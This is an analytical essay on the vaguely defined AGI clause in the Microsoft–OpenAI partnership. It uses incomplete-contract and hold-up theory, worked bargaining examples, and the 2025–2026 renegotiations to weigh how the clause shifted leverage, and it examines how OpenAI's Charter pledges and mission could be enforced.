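So far the argument has assumed that both companies know the same things. In Spier's model (*Incomplete Contracts and Signalling*, 1992), the party offering the contract knows something the other doesn't. She proved that if drafting or enforcing the contract costs anything, this private information leads the parties to leave more out than they would if both were fully informed. A party may leave a term out because of what asking for it would reveal. For example, someone who asks for detailed divorce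 terms in a prenuptial agreement may only be careful, but their partner might reasonably wonder whether they expect the marriage to fail.

In 2019, either company could have revealed its private views by asking for a detailed test of AGI. If OpenAI had asked for a test that a system might pass within five years, Microsoft could have concluded that OpenAI's researchers thought AGI was close, and offered less for a licence that might soon lose its most valuable part. If Microsoft had insisted on a detailed test, OpenAI might have concluded that Microsoft valued OpenAI's technology more than it had let on, and asked for more money. OpenAI might also have worried that Microsoft was already preparing for a lawsuit. Both companies could avoid these problems by copying a sentence from OpenAI's Charter and moving on to the price.

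Choi and Triantis find this sort of explanation plausible but incomplete. If every company avoids precise terms to look confident, vague terms are no longer evidence of confidence, and all the companies face more expensive disputes. Merging companies also negotiate openly, and in exact figures, about what the buyer must pay if the deal fails. It would be odd if they could discuss that payment without embarrassment but not the events that might cause the failure, although Choi and Triantis accept that the causes may be the more sensitive subject.

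The signalling explanation has the same problem when applied to AGI. OpenAI had publicly said it intended to build AGI, and the contract set out what would happen to the licence if it did, so the companies had already raised the subject. A detailed test could still have revealed which abilities OpenAI expected its models to have and how soon. That may have been worth hiding, but it is a smaller secret than the theory assumes.

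### Leaving open what a court could check

Some of the alternatives to "AGI", such as a date or a payment, would have been very easy for a court to check. *Constructive Ambiguity* (Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai, 2015) summarises an argument by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston (1998) for sometimes leaving even such terms open. Suppose a contract can't fully specify what one party must do, because some of it is too costly to describe or impossible to prove. It may then be better to leave some of the other party's obligations open as well, so that the other party can respond to how it is being treated.

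For example, a contract can require OpenAI to hand over a model, but it can hardly require OpenAI's researchers to share their know-how helpfully when Microsoft's engineers call with questions. If the contract had fixed every dollar Microsoft would invest, Microsoft would have had no lawful way to respond if the researchers were unhelpful. Instead, it had an option to invest a second billion dollars. A court could easily have enforced a firm promise to invest that money, but the option let Microsoft see how OpenAI behaved first.

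OpenAI's power to declare AGI might likewise have influenced its partner's behavior. The board could wait longer to declare AGI if the partner supplied computing power promptly and took safety seriously, and less long if it didn't. But Bernheim and Whinston's argument fits this case less well, because it explains why parties would leave out something they could have specified and proved, and nobody in 2019 knew how to specify or prove AGI. At most, it helps to explain why the companies tied the end of the licence to AGI rather than to a fixed date.

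### When an expensive lawsuit is useful

These arguments all treat the cost of a lawsuit as something the parties accept in return for some other benefit. Choi and Triantis argue that the cost itself can be useful, because it discourages people with weak cases from suing.

Suppose OpenAI declares AGI and Microsoft has to decide whether to challenge it. Keeping the licence is worth 100 to Microsoft, a lawsuit would cost it 40, and the court gets such questions right 70 percent of the time. If the declaration was premature, Microsoft can expect to gain 70 − 40 = 30 by suing, so it sues. If the declaration was justified, Microsoft would win only if the court made a mistake, and its expected result is 30 − 40 = −10, so it doesn't sue. Even though the court is wrong 30 percent of the time, Microsoft challenges every premature declaration and none of the justified ones. OpenAI knows this, so it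 has less to gain from declaring AGI too early.

A cheap, precise trigger wouldn't sort the cases this way. If the contract's trigger were a model passing a test, Microsoft would enforce the result whenever it was favourable, even when the test was wrong.

The same sorting can help the parties to renegotiate. Choi and Triantis describe a company that has agreed to a takeover and then suffers a shock. If the damage is slight, the business is worth $60 to its owner and $100 to the buyer, so the deal should go ahead. If it is severe, the business is worth $50 to the owner and nothing to the buyer, so they should call it off. Only the owner knows which it is. Suppose a fall in the share price lets the buyer withdraw automatically. Owners of healthy and ruined businesses will both offer a discount to save the deal, and the buyer can't tell them apart. If the owner instead has to bring an expensive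 lawsuit over a vague clause, the owner of a healthy business has more reason to file. Filing is then some evidence that the business is sound, and the two sides can make a new deal. The evidence is imperfect, because if filing always led to a new deal, owners of ruined businesses would file too.

Vague terms work better here only if the court's decision depends at least partly on the truth and the cost of suing is neither too small nor too large compared with what is at stake. The AGI clause meets these conditions rather poorly. In the example, any cost between 30 and 70 would work. But if the licence were worth 1,000 and a lawsuit still cost 40, Microsoft would sue even when it was probably wrong, because a 30 percent chance of winning 1,000 is worth 300. By 2025 the licence supported products across Microsoft's business, and no plausible legal bill would have deterred the company. Choi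 and Triantis suggest that parties can deal with this problem by limiting the stakes, for example by agreeing on a fixed sum in damages. No such limit appears in the published accounts of the AGI clause.

The model also works only if the party that might sue is the one that knows the truth. In a merger, that party is the owner, which knows its own business best. After a declaration of AGI, Microsoft would be the party that might sue, but OpenAI would know most about the system. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models would narrow that gap, though perhaps not by much for a system that OpenAI had just built.

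### As AGI gets closer

The savings in the worked example came from two assumptions, that a dispute was unlikely and that whoever decided it would usually be right. Both were easier to believe in 2019 than they are now. Suppose the chance of a dispute rises from 20 to 80 percent, because there are now systems that some informed people would call AGI. Suppose also that these systems are hard to classify, so that the decision-maker is wrong half the time. The vague definition then costs

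2 + 0.8 × (60 + 0.5 × 100) = 90,

which is more than the 70 for the precise one. Something like this might have happened over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 if the AGI clause had still been in force. With billions of dollars in revenue payments depending on the answer, OpenAI's president could hardly have left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai offer a way to judge when a contract is too vague. They think intellectual property licences are unusually well suited to "ambiguity", which for them includes vague wording, open standards and gaps, because such licences often last ten years or more, involve a continuing relationship, and deal with technology that nobody can forecast. Even so, they would keep ambiguity out of the deal's core terms. Whether a term is core depends on how likely the event it covers is, how much that event matters, and how soon it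 might happen.

From Microsoft's point of view in 2019, AGI's low probability and distance favoured a vague term, but its enormous potential importance did not. By 2025 it was hard to call AGI peripheral on any of these grounds. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai also insist on judging a clause by what the parties could expect when they signed it. That standard protects the drafters of 2019 from criticism based on later events, but it gives less protection to the companies for announcing in February 2026 that their definition of AGI was "unchanged".

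Defenders of vague terms have a good reply, which is that nobody has to live with the 2019 wording until AGI arrives. The companies can start with a cheap definition and write a better one if the question becomes urgent. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that it does. Suppose also that a precise definition would still cost 20 to draft at that point but, with so much more known about the technology, would have only a 20 percent chance of being wrong. The expected cost of waiting is

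2 + 0.2 × (20 + 0.2 × 100) = 10.

That is half the cost of keeping the vague definition throughout, and a seventh of the cost of being precise from the start. A vague first contract may also make later negotiations easier. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai describe an experiment in which people who received more detailed contracts trusted each other less and cooperated less afterwards. They caution that nobody has yet measured this effect in real business deals.

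Microsoft and OpenAI's conduct fits this reply fairly well. They reportedly revised the AGI terms in 2023, then revised them again in 2025 and 2026, all before OpenAI had declared AGI. Their case is a strong example for anyone arguing that sophisticated companies can safely begin with a vague term.

But waiting costs only 10 if both companies are willing to sign the new definition later. In 2019 neither could be sure which of them the loose wording would help, so they had little reason to fight over it. By 2025 each had a much better idea, and it took them ten months from OpenAI's restructuring announcement to reach a new agreement. They reached one partly because OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, which gave it a reason to make concessions. If Microsoft had been the only one that needed something, OpenAI could have kept the old wording or charged a great deal to change it.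 The 20 in the calculation covers drafting but not what the other side might charge to sign.

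## The case that vague terms favour whoever may decide

The New York Times reported that the AGI clause was originally meant to keep a company like Microsoft from misusing the technology, but that by late 2024 OpenAI's executives had come to see it as "a path to a better contract" (quoted in Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*). They could use the clause this way without having built AGI.

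Sceptics of vague terms would say this was predictable. If a contract lets one side decide when a loosely defined event has happened, that side can ask for concessions in return for waiting. It may never need to declare that the event has happened, as long as the other side believes it could.

### Control rights and hold-up

The economic theory behind this view starts from the premise that no contract covers everything. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover whatever it leaves out. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book and later wants more. If the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to allow one. A printer who owns the press will probably agree, since both sides can profit, but he can charge more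 than he could if the publisher owned it.

Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The contract requires pure coal but can't list every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. Since the plant has no other mine nearby, the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, a problem economists call hold-up.

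Hart assumes that the plant's owners anticipate this. They may build halfway between several mines instead, even though every load of coal then costs more to transport. The two sides can always renegotiate over ash, but by then the plant has already been built in a worse location.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset. In its example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a rich passenger. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the passenger to cooperate. A three-way split gives him 80, less than the 100 he would spend, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need the skipper, who is easy to replace. He then gets half of the 240, or 120, so he learns it.

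The AGI clause also gave OpenAI a power to exclude, since a declaration of AGI by its board would have shut Microsoft out of the most advanced models. The theory is about owning assets, so applying it to a contract term stretches it a little. The right to declare AGI was also a specific right, at least as OpenAI described the agreement. But the loose definition left open much that an exact one would have settled, and the board could decide it.

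Hart cites a study by Kaplan and Strömberg, who found that venture capital investors often gain control of a start-up if its earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and give up most of their control if it does very well. The AGI clause was similar, because Microsoft would have lost rights just when OpenAI succeeded. But an accountant can check a start-up's earnings, so neither founders nor investors would gain much by interpreting the term creatively.

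### How the clause can change a deal without a declaration

A simple bargain shows where the power comes from. Suppose cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI is worth 100 in total, and each would get 30 if negotiations failed (its "disagreement payoff"). Cooperating then adds 40, and if the companies split that gain evenly, each ends up with 50.

Now add the clause. If negotiations fail, OpenAI will declare AGI and Microsoft will challenge the declaration. If it survives the challenge, it moves 20 from Microsoft to OpenAI. The lawsuit costs each side 5, and the declaration has a 50 percent chance of surviving. On average, Microsoft would then get

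30 − 10 − 5 = 15

from a breakdown, and OpenAI would get

30 + 10 − 5 = 35.

Those add up to 50, so cooperation now adds another 50, or 25 each. Microsoft ends up with 40 and OpenAI with 60. OpenAI has gained 10 even though it hasn't declared AGI and nobody has gone to court.

An expert panel reduces this effect by making a doubtful declaration less likely to succeed. If the chance falls to 10 percent, the result is much closer to an even split:

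| Arrangement | Microsoft's disagreement payoff | OpenAI's disagreement payoff | Agreed split (Microsoft : OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI clause | 30 | 30 | 50 : 50 |
| Board declares, 50% chance of success | 15 | 35 | 40 : 60 |
| Panel must agree, 10% chance of success | 23 | 27 | 48 : 52 |

Grossman and Hart, too, assume an even split of the gains, and in their model control strengthens an owner's bargaining position only by improving what it would get if the two sides failed to agree, which never happens. If they are right, the fact that OpenAI never declared AGI under the contract is no evidence that the clause was harmless.

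The last row of the table overstates OpenAI's advantage. With a 10 percent chance of success, a declaration would bring OpenAI 2 on average and cost it 5. OpenAI would be better off not declaring, and Microsoft should realise this, ignore the threat and insist on 50. In this example, the threat is credible only if the chance of success is above 25 percent. Below that, OpenAI's advantage disappears, unless Microsoft thinks the board might declare AGI out of conviction, even at a loss.

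The example also shows that vague wording isn't always best for the party that decides. If the contract had an exact test and OpenAI's system clearly passed it, Microsoft would have no reason to sue, and OpenAI could get 70. If the system clearly failed, OpenAI would be back to 50. A vague definition is most useful to OpenAI before it has built anything that would pass an exact test, because it can use the possibility of a successful declaration to bargain.

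### Whether Microsoft invested less

Hold-up theory predicts that the clause would also have made Microsoft more reluctant to invest. Suppose Microsoft can spend 14 on fitting OpenAI's models into its products, which would add 20 to the value of cooperating. If the partnership broke down, the work would still be worth 10 to Microsoft if it kept its licence, but nothing if it didn't. If the two companies split the gains from cooperating evenly, Microsoft gets half of what the work adds to the partnership plus half of what the work would be worth to it after a breakdown. With the licence, that is 10 + 5 = 15, more than the 14 it spends, so Microsoft does the work.

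If OpenAI has a 50 percent chance of ending the licence after a breakdown, the work adds only 5 on average to Microsoft's disagreement payoff. Microsoft's return falls to 10 + 2.5 = 12.5, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't do the work. OpenAI then loses the 5 of the 20 it would have received, so the power to extract more from a partner can leave its holder with less money.

OpenAI seems to have noticed this problem. In December 2024 it was considering dropping the clause to unlock billions of dollars of future investment, according to Today in the Markets' *OpenAI seeks to unlock investment by ditching ‘AGI’ clause with Microsoft*, which said the clause could discourage Microsoft from investing more. Altman said that month that OpenAI would have picked a different structure if it had known how much capital it would need.

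OpenAI's employees also complained that Microsoft wasn't supplying enough computing power, and some said Microsoft would be to blame if another company built human-level AI first, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?*. But OpenAI expected its annual computing costs to reach $37.5 billion by 2029, and a supplier might hesitate over costs that large under any contract.

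The evidence that the clause held Microsoft back is otherwise fairly weak. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI while the clause was in force. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board set a target return of $92 billion on that money, rising by 20 percent a year from 2025, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. The possible reward may have been large enough to outweigh the risk.

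Microsoft had other reasons to develop its own models. In an April 2022 email, Nadella worried that Microsoft would become "the next IBM" and OpenAI the next Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* IBM had outsourced its personal computer's operating system to Microsoft, which then became the more important company. Microsoft could have lost out in the same way even with a permanent licence to every model OpenAI built.

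### The talks of 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft could each threaten the other in 2025. OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of breaking antitrust law, which *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (Axios, 2025) called risky because it could lead to tighter government oversight of OpenAI too. OpenAI had also discussed asking for a federal review of the contract's terms, according to *OpenAI weighs “nuclear option” of antitrust complaint against Microsoft* (Edwards, 2025). Another report claimed that OpenAI might declare AGI on the basis of a coding agent that could outperform an advanced human programmer.

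Microsoft's main threat was to leave the talks and rely on its existing contract through 2030. It was ready to do this, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft wants to cut OpenAI’s “AGI escape hatch”*, and people inside OpenAI called it Microsoft's own "nuclear option". OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and new financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year. As much as $10 billion was at risk, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

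A declaration of AGI would have done little to help OpenAI meet that deadline. The company would still have needed Microsoft's consent, and a court case could easily have run past New Year's Eve. A coding agent was also a weak candidate for AGI under the contract's definition, since programming is only one kind of work. The chance of success might have been well below the 50 percent in the example.

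Nolan (2025) reports in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft nevertheless worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely on the basis of a high-performing model, and she counts the expert panel as a win for Microsoft. By adding the panel, the October agreement reduced the chance that a doubtful declaration would succeed. By letting Microsoft keep its main licence after AGI, it also reduced the amount that would change hands if one did (the 20 in the example).

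In return, Microsoft approved the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala called the loss of cloud exclusivity a "major concession", but told Nolan that Microsoft had been struggling to supply enough computing power anyway. OpenAI also promised to buy far more from Azure, so it is hard to say which company gained more, even on cloud computing.

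These terms don't reveal what the AGI clause was worth, because the agreement covered too many other things. Suppose, in the earlier example, that Microsoft could also block OpenAI's restructuring if talks broke down, and that this would lower OpenAI's disagreement payoff from 35 to 15. That is the same as Microsoft's, so the split would return to 50:50. An observer who saw only the even split might conclude that neither company had any power over the other, when each had a lot.

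The size of Microsoft's stake doesn't settle the question either, because the companies disagreed about what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion, according to court filings that GeekWire reviewed. If Microsoft had simply exchanged its $92 billion target return for shares, it would have received about 26 percent of the company at Goldman's valuation and more than half at Morgan Stanley's highest. The companies surely used a more complicated calculation, since Microsoft had no guarantee of receiving the $92 billion. But the valuation dispute could have changed Microsoft's stake by far more than a change to the AGI clause would have.

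### Who gained and who lost

Microsoft bore the risk of the original clause but had removed most of it by October 2025. Its shares rose 2 percent on the day of the announcement. By April 2026, losing OpenAI's models would also have hurt Microsoft less, because it was using its own models and other companies' models. But it still depended heavily on OpenAI as a customer. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that about 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders came from OpenAI. A breakdown in the relationship would therefore be expensive for Microsoft whatever happened to its licence.

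The clause could have benefited OpenAI's other investors by one day freeing the company's best technology from Microsoft's licence, but it also complicated the restructuring they wanted. The October agreement released the money that SoftBank, Thrive and others had promised on condition that OpenAI restructured. It also still allowed OpenAI to stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once a panel verified AGI. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion. If the 20 percent applied to all of that revenue, the payments came to about $4 billion a year. The April 2026 amendment capped the total payments instead of letting them end once AGI was verified.

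Whether the nonprofit benefited from the vague term is hardest to judge. Its board held the power to declare AGI so that it could keep the technology from commercial misuse, but the commercial company had the most obvious use for that power, as leverage in negotiations. After the restructuring, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the company, worth around $130 billion at the $500 billion valuation of the time. The Foundation committed $25 billion to health and to helping society cope with AI. The published terms put no price on the AGI clause, so outsiders can't tell how much, if anything, the Foundation received for giving it up.

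Rival cloud companies gained even though they were not party to Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. Microsoft had allowed OpenAI to sign a deal of roughly $10 billion with Oracle in 2024, and Google followed in the summer of 2025. Six days after the October agreement closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's remaining exclusivity was to last until AGI, so its rivals would have benefited from a declaration that AGI had been reached, but they got the same access without one in April 2026.

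The public lost a safeguard, though perhaps a weak one. Under the original terms, the nonprofit's board could in theory have withheld AGI from Microsoft for the public's benefit. That protection depended on the board being willing to use it, and it did not restrain OpenAI itself. Regulators secured a different safeguard in the California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), which keeps OpenAI's safety committee within the nonprofit and requires a contract giving it "an effective approval right". The committee's authority covers how OpenAI develops and releases models, whether or not anyone calls them AGI.

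### Reputation and the risk of a lawsuit

Sceptics of this account can reply that a self-serving declaration would have done OpenAI more harm than good, because Microsoft would have sued and other companies would have become wary of signing contracts with OpenAI.

The example already includes the cost of a lawsuit, and it probably exaggerates how much a lawsuit would deter OpenAI. It sets legal costs at 5, a quarter of the 20 in dispute, but no real legal bill would come near a quarter of what Microsoft's licence was worth. Even under the October 2025 terms, a 10 percent chance of ending payments of $4 billion a year would have been worth $400 million a year. Damage to OpenAI's reputation could have cost it much more than the legal bill.

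Suppose that lost trust would reduce OpenAI's payoff from declaring AGI by another 4. Its disagreement payoff falls from 35 to 31, and the split moves from 40:60 to 42:58. If the damage is 8 instead, OpenAI would lose 13 in total by declaring AGI and gain only 10 on average, so the threat is no longer credible and the split returns to 50:50. A moderate concern for reputation therefore barely limits OpenAI's power, but a slightly stronger one removes it.

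Grossman and Hart leave reputation out of their model, which treats the relationship as a single event. But OpenAI needed new investors and suppliers almost every year. Some of them might have refused to deal with a company that had used a vague definition to escape its largest contract, or at least asked for tighter wording. Others, including rival cloud providers, stood to gain from OpenAI's independence and might have forgiven the company fairly quickly.

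The damage would also depend on how plausible the declaration was. If OpenAI had called GPT-3 an AGI in 2020, it would have looked dishonest. If informed people had disagreed about whether a system was AGI, OpenAI could have said that it was honestly applying the definition both companies had signed. The risk to OpenAI's reputation therefore protects Microsoft much less in borderline cases than when the claim is absurd, which is also when Microsoft would be most likely to win in court.

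A board that declared AGI would also have had to survive the reaction inside OpenAI. The directors had the authority to fire Altman in 2023 and did so, but he was back within days. Cutting off the company's largest investor could have been at least as disruptive, and Microsoft had good reason to doubt that the directors would try it without the support of Altman and most of the staff.

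## The case that the definitions state a mission and rest on reputation

A board that needs its staff's support is under a restraint that appears in no contract. A more generous view of OpenAI's definition of AGI is that such restraints were always supposed to enforce it, and that nobody expected a judge to apply it.

OpenAI first wrote its definition of AGI for the Charter, before Microsoft invested. Prospective staff and funders could learn from the definition that OpenAI wanted to build something far more ambitious than a better translation program. OpenAI added that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. People can decide whether to support that goal without knowing exactly which system will count, much as donors to a cancer charity don't need a definition of "cure".

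The mission seems to have mattered to staff. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general, quotes former employees who called its nonprofit-controlled structure "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". Those former employees were supporting Musk's lawsuit, so the two sides agreed on this point.

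According to the same letter, many potential investors also declined to join recent funding rounds because the structure built around the mission kept the company from offering ordinary shares. The company's stated purpose is easier to believe because it lost the company potential funding.

### Promises that hold without a court

Robert Scott, in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Indefinite Agreements* (2003), studied cases in which American courts refused to enforce agreements because the terms were too indefinite. In a classic example, an architect promised a draftsman a "fair share" of his profits. Scott noticed that many of the parties could have added terms that a court could check for little extra cost, but chose not to.

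His explanation draws on experiments in which many people repay generous treatment and punish unfair treatment, even when doing so costs them money. If enough people behave this way, a vague promise can hold without a court to enforce it. The draftsman works hard because he expects a decent bonus, and the architect pays one because he wants the draftsman to keep working hard. An exact formula could spoil this by leading the draftsman to neglect work it doesn't reward, which is much the same reason baseball teams seldom pay by the home run.

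Arnoud Boot, Stuart Greenbaum and Anjan Thakor explain in *Reputation and Discretion in Financial Contracting* (1993) why a firm might prefer a promise it can legally break. One of their examples is the "highly confident" letter, in which an investment bank says it is highly confident of raising the money for a takeover but doesn't guarantee it. If the bank then raises the money, clients learn something about the bank that they wouldn't have learned if a court could have forced it to pay. If the bank gets into serious trouble, it can break the promise and lose some of its reputation instead of money it needs to survive.

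OpenAI's mission could work in both ways. Engineers might accept a vague promise about humanity if they sensed that the company would take it seriously, and they could leave if it didn't. Each time OpenAI voluntarily put the mission ahead of revenue, outsiders would have more reason to trust the company.

Both theories need the company to care about its future reputation. Suppose that a good name is worth 10 a year to a company, and that the company loses all of it by breaking a promise. If there is a 90 percent chance each year that business will continue as usual for another year, the future value of that good name is

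10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

The company will therefore keep its promise unless it can gain more than 90 by breaking it. Now suppose it expects AGI to transform its market soon, so that the chance of another ordinary year falls to 50 percent. Its good name is then worth only

10 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 10.

The first company to build AGI might make an enormous amount of money, so it could easily gain more from breaking a promise than it would have before. Reputation would then protect the mission least when AGI arrives, which is the time the mission was written for. A company that expected to need public trust even more after AGI would have a reason to behave better, but only if it believed the public could still act against it.

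### The pledge to stop competing

One promise in OpenAI's Charter would test this directly. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

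Almost every part of the pledge is open to interpretation:

| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "Value-aligned, safety-conscious" | Whose values count, and how much caution is enough |
| "Comes close to building AGI" | How close, and which system would count |
| "Before we do" | What happens if OpenAI expects to finish first, or at about the same time |
| "Better-than-even chance of success" | Who makes the estimate, and whether success means building AGI or building it safely |
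| "Stop competing" | Whether OpenAI would stop training models, selling them, or both, and for how long |
| "Start assisting" | Whether OpenAI would offer staff, money, computing power or its own models, and what happens if the other project refuses |

The probability is less exact than it looks because it is a forecast of a vaguely defined event. A forecaster might give a rival a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years if AGI only has to do most office work, and 25 percent if it must also do physical work. The example trigger would be met only under the first definition, although the forecaster's view of the technology is the same under both.

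OpenAI's confidence in its own research also matters, because an executive who expects to have AGI soon will seldom conclude that someone else is about to build it first. Shortly before Astra's release, Altman said he expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates who monitor the company's restructuring.

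In the pledge's defence, nobody in 2018 could have known who OpenAI's rivals would be or what help they might need, so a detailed commitment would probably have been wrong. OpenAI also took the pledge seriously enough to list it in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, beside the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives "with a good outcome".

The harder problem is that a company's reputation can suffer only from a breach that people can see. Outsiders need to be fairly sure that OpenAI broke its word, though they need less proof than a court would. If a rival came close to AGI and OpenAI kept competing, OpenAI could say that the rival wasn't safety-conscious or had only a 40 percent chance of success. Most people couldn't check either claim. A client of an investment bank, by contrast, can easily see whether the money for the takeover arrived.

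### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, the day before OpenAI announced its amended agreement with Microsoft, the company published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It kept the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and set out five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It used the term AGI only twice, without defining it, and left out the pledge to stop competing.

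He replaced it with a statement that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could involve slowing down, which is a real commitment if OpenAI means it. But a company can collaborate with a rival on safety and still try to beat it, and the new wording gives no example of when the collaboration would start.

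The change had a principled reason. The pledge would have had OpenAI support one leading project, but Altman now wanted to prevent a handful of companies from controlling superintelligence. According to Euronews (2026), he had written on his blog earlier that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was for nobody to have the ring.

OpenAI's pledge to step aside for a safety-conscious rival was still in the Charter on its website in September, and the new principles don't withdraw it. Euronews's conclusion that OpenAI would no longer step aside therefore goes further than the evidence. But Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had given little public sign of how it regarded the pledge, and asked it to state in its first annual report on the mission whether it was still committed and how it would carry the pledge out.

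Altman promised in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". If OpenAI has given up the pledge, it has already fallen short of that promise. If the pledge still stands, anyone who reads only the newer document will miss the most demanding commitment the company has made.

The new principles also differ from OpenAI's 2018 warning to prospective investors that money might have an uncertain role after AGI. Altman now addresses the general public, and suggests that governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can share in the value AI creates. He cites OpenAI's huge spending on computing power as a sign of its belief in universal prosperity, and doesn't warn that investors might never see a return.

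The old warning stated a mission, but its vague language about AGI also had a legal use as a defence for OpenAI. An investor who had read it would have found it hard to claim later that OpenAI had promised him a profit. OpenAI's lawyers used similar warnings in their 2025 letter as evidence that the company had always put its charitable purpose first.

OpenAI had revised its mission before with little consequence. American charities must describe their mission in their annual tax returns, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024. The 2016 return gave the goal of advancing "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2021 return introduced "general-purpose artificial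 intelligence", the 2022 return added the word "safely", and the 2024 return cut nearly everything except the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement attracted attention, including a Fortune article, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). That attention was a reputational penalty, but a mild one for a company that was raising tens of billions of dollars.

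### Who can enforce a mission

OpenAI's critics argue that its mission was meant to be enforceable in court. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that the founders chose a nonprofit because it would have a "legally enforceable duty" to favour the public over investors. Charity law does give the mission some force, but it does much less to settle what AGI means.

OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation doesn't mention AGI. The nonprofit's purpose was to fund research, development and distribution of "technology related to artificial intelligence", according to the copy in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The Delaware Department of Justice wrote in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that OpenAI was incorporated in 2015 with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The department was crediting the founders with a term that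 OpenAI added to its legal purpose later.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) uses the term AGI three times without defining it. It requires OpenAI's new public benefit corporation to have the same mission as the nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the corporation's certificate also states that mission. The statement describes the certificate in detail and mentions no definition of AGI in it.

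The memorandum does point indirectly to a definition, because it requires the corporation to publish the Charter, which contains one. Five months earlier, OpenAI's lawyers had cited that definition in a footnote to their letter. A judge in San Francisco, where disputes under the memorandum would be heard, would therefore probably start with "most economically valuable work" and have to interpret that phrase.

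It is less clear whether the Charter's pledge binds the corporation. California obtained a promise to "publish" the Charter, which describes the principles the corporation "will use". Delaware's officials described a commitment to use those principles, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned for such concessions, nevertheless concluded that the pledge would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

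OpenAI may also be free to rewrite the Charter. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the mission stated in the corporation's certificate, but the memorandum requires no such notice for changes to the Charter. The memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address, which could mean the text as of October 2025 or whatever OpenAI later posts there.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California are the outsiders with the most power to act. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Either attorney general could go to court if the nonprofit's directors neglected their duties, and both have said they are watching. But they can choose not to act, and private citizens can't easily take their place. California refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, which left him to argue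 his own case as a donor.

Directors can act sooner. When the corporation's board makes safety and security decisions, it must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had met no resistance. But as of September 2026, he was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the corporation's, so the other members were supervising a company they also helped to run.

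Shareholders have some power over those directors but little reason to use it for the mission. They can remove a director of the corporation by a two-thirds vote, but no more than one-third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit voted its 26 percent against a removal, it would take about nine-tenths of all the other shares to pass. Microsoft, with 27 percent, could then have blocked the removal by abstaining. A director with the support of the nonprofit's board is therefore hard to remove, whether he puts safety before profit or profit before safety.

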